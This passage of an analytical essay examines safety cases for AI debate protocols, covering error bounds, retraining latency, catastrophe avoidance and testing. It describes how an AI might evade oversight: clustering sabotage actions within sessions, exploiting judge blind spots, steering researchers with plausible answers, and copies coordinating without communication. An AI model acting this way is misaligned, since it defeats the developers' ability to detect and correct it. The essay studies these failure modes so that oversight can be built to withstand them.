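*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. The defender breaks the question down and answers every sub-question. The attacker first checks whether the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, and if it is, the defender loses. Otherwise the attacker picks a sub-question at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and they debate that one next. The attacker never has to know which answer is false. If the defender says two thirds of the studies support a false conclusion, a study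 chosen at random from those two thirds has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing a lie.

A single debate with d levels catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/m^d, which is 1/1,024 for m = 4 and d = 5. This bound holds for every question, not just on average, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

This protocol also lets developers widen the tolerance. Suppose the defender earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and an honest defender can always win. If a defender's average reward is within α of 1, it gives false answers to at most 1,024α of the questions, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% requires an α of about 0.00005. If the developers instead run about 4,700 debates on each question and reward the defender only for winning all of them, they catch a false answer about 99% of the time, and an α of about 0.05 is enough for the same error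 rate. This takes thousands of times as much computation, but checking every branch would take nearly 10 billion judgements if there were 99 sub-questions at each level.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only obtain human judgements one at a time. In this example, a checker that is right 99% of the time would need about 1,000 human judgements.

The second key claim still has several gaps. Both protocols reject true conclusions that depend on a single delicate step, which is safe but makes debate less useful, and nobody knows how many research questions have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability blank. They also expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts, because judges may share biases or fail to notice when a term changes meaning between sub-claims. The new theorems don't address this problem, since human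 judgement is their standard of truth.

Correct answers can also do harm. Pfau points out that a model can steer researchers away from a promising direction with responses that each look reasonable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that honest debaters who keep to their task can still put information in the transcript that they should not disclose.

### Does training get there?

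The evidence for the first key claim is much thinner. Buhl and colleagues would support it with a proof that suitable debaters exist, and with signs that the rewards have stopped improving. They cite efficient methods for solving games small enough to write out as a table to argue that training can find these debaters in a reasonable time. They call this weak evidence, because debate between neural networks is not such a game. They also admit that the current sketch can't rule out that the models failed to explore better strategies. Their confidence that this is the main remaining problem is mostly a hunch, so they left that evidence blank too.

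Progress in 2026 has supported this claim less than it has the second. In June, Irving said that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments and that nobody could prove that current oversight methods scale, even in a toy setting. The corrected theorem and the protocol of Li and colleagues came out later, but neither shows that gradient descent reaches an equilibrium. Resolution, a research organization that Irving and other former AISI staff helped found in 2026, says that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It plans to prove guarantees under assumptions about training and bring real training closer to those assumptions, rather than prove asymptotic guarantees for networks.

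The proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has the same gap. It considers an AI that learns to match the predictions of a Bayesian posterior. Because the same posterior governs both training and use, the question of how the model generalizes reduces to how well training minimized the objective. The paper leaves the corrections for limited data and computation to later work, and those corrections determine how far the guarantee applies to a real training run.

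### When a good average is enough

The third and fourth key claims use a condition from Paul Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Suppose an AI makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most utility that any single decision can cost, assuming good decisions afterwards. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. With a perfect objective, its regret, here the total utility it loses compared with an aligned AI, should be at most of order

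ρk√T.

"Of order" means up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1, ρ = 1 and k = 10, the AI loses at most 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions, it loses at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. When the inputs change, the AI may do badly until retraining corrects it, but the low stakes limit the harm in the meantime, so nobody has to predict the new inputs.

Only average performance therefore matters to the company, since no small number of decisions can account for much of the total value. The bound is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with that total. It is also a theorem only for convex losses, which have no poor local minima where training can get stuck. Neural network losses aren't convex, and Christiano had only informal reasons to expect a similar bound for them.

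Debate doesn't provide a perfect objective either. If a fraction f of decisions is still wrong at equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues give the bound as

ρk√T + ρfT.

With k = 10 and f = 0.001, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions, and after that the second one dominates. More retraining then hardly helps, and the average loss settles at about ρf.

To keep the error rate down, the sketch uses debate on every answer and action and retrains the AI every k steps. The fourth key claim then requires that sabotage take more bad actions than the AI can commit before it is next retrained. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions between retrainings, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. On average, the AI commits one bad action in that period, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in 9 million.

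But an average error rate doesn't guarantee that errors are independent. An AI that commits ten bad actions in one session out of ten, and none in the others, has the same error rate and can commit sabotage in 10% of its sessions. UK AISI's agenda acknowledges that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, while a sufficiently advanced model might control where they occur. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, but they need more than an average over all sessions to limit the number of errors in one session.

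The sketch also has a version of the model debate the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each of ten debates had an independent 50% chance of catching a false paper, only one false paper in 1,024 would get through. But if the paper exploits a blind spot in the judge, all ten debates could fail to catch the false paper.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly. In established safety engineering, a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, while AI safety cases tend to justify a finished system at deployment. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because the resets and continued training control risks during use, but its claims about equilibrium still mainly justify what training has produced.

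### When one mistake is too many

If a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total value at stake and the low-stakes bound is useless, because retraining would come after the damage. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth key claims fail in this case. One of their ideas is to apply the debate training to candidate actions before the AI carries them out, but they don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

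*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows how much more a guarantee against catastrophe requires than low total regret. It scores each decision by its probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplies these probabilities instead of adding them. An agent with a 1% risk on each of 10,000 decisions has a total regret of 100 in the usual sense. That is the square root of the number of decisions, which would count as good performance when the stakes are low. But the agent's chance of getting through all 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44. To have a 99% chance, it needs an average risk of about one in a million per decision.

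An agent can't learn to avoid catastrophe by trial and error, because it may not survive its first bad trial. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do. They also assume that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. In the worst case, even with both assumptions and a perfectly safe mentor, the agent either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in another, so an agent that asks about only a few regions has to guess in the rest.

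The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy also comes from a class simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The agent can then follow a policy learned from the mentor's answers, but ask for help whenever the situation is too different from those where it saw the mentor take the action it is about to take. As the number of decisions grows, the agent's total chance of causing a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided goes to zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help.

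These limits can take a long time to matter. The bound on the number of questions grows as T^(5/6) if each situation is described by one number, and as T^(41/42) if it takes ten. Leaving out constants, a million decisions would allow 100,000 questions in the first case and about 720,000 in the second. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to agents whose actions change their environment permanently. It proves that both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps.

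For the coding assistant, the mentor could be an engineer who approves unfamiliar commands. The assumption about similar situations would be risky if the assistant judged similarity by wording, because a command that deletes a test database may differ by one letter from one that deletes the live database. The assistant would need a measure of similarity that treats these two commands as very different.

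### A chance over runs is not a rate over cases

The difference matters most when a company can tolerate some errors but not many. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an assistant, each copy makes 100 decisions, and the company can tolerate 2,000 errors in total. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100 errors, which is within the limit. If there is instead a 1% chance that training produced an assistant that is always wrong, there is a 1% chance of 100,000 errors.

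Using more copies doesn't reduce that chance, because all the copies have the same weights. If three assistants had independent 1% error rates, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, but three copies of a bad assistant would all be wrong together. Buhl and colleagues also mention that separate sessions might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying system. Resetting the datacentre would not prevent this.

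Testing helps if a bad assistant misbehaves often enough. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a bad assistant, and a bad assistant misbehaves on 10% of test cases. After 100 clean tests, the chance that the company has a bad assistant is about one in 4 million. But if a bad assistant misbehaves on only one case in a million, 100 clean tests leave the chance at almost exactly 1%. Even a million clean tests only lower it to about 0.4%.

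The risk of producing at least one bad model also grows with each new model. If a company trains 40 models and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad, that risk is 33%. The debate sketch treats its claims as either true or false, but Buhl and colleagues say that a real safety case should use probabilities. Such a case would need the probability that the run succeeded and the error rate if it did. A proof that every approximate equilibrium has an error rate of at most 5% limits the error rate of a successful run, but doesn't show how likely the run was to succeed.

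### Who gains from a wider set

Widening the set of models can only remove forced behaviours and add permitted ones. A narrow definition therefore helps a developer claim that every model is safe, and a wide one helps a critic claim that some are unsafe. If the reward penalizes every misuse of the password, the developer can truthfully say that no exactly optimal assistant misuses it. At a tolerance of 0.001, the critic can truthfully say that some near-optimal assistant misuses it whenever it can. The developer's claim doesn't cover the assistant on sale, which scores below the optimum, and the critic's claim doesn't show how likely that assistant is to be one that misuses the password.

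The critic and the developer swap preferred definitions if the critic claims that all the models are dangerous. In the example where one test in two hundred is wrong, the critic would count only assistants that get full reward, because those have to take a shortcut. The developer would also count assistants that get 99% of the reward, because those don't have to. Each side can therefore use one definition in the password example and the other in the test example without saying anything false.

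A narrower definition makes it easier to prove that every model in the set is safe, but harder to show that training has produced one of those models. The developer has to show both, because the proof covers the released model only if that model is in the set. The prover-estimator theorem, for example, has a tolerance so small that a company could hardly show that its own debaters are within it.
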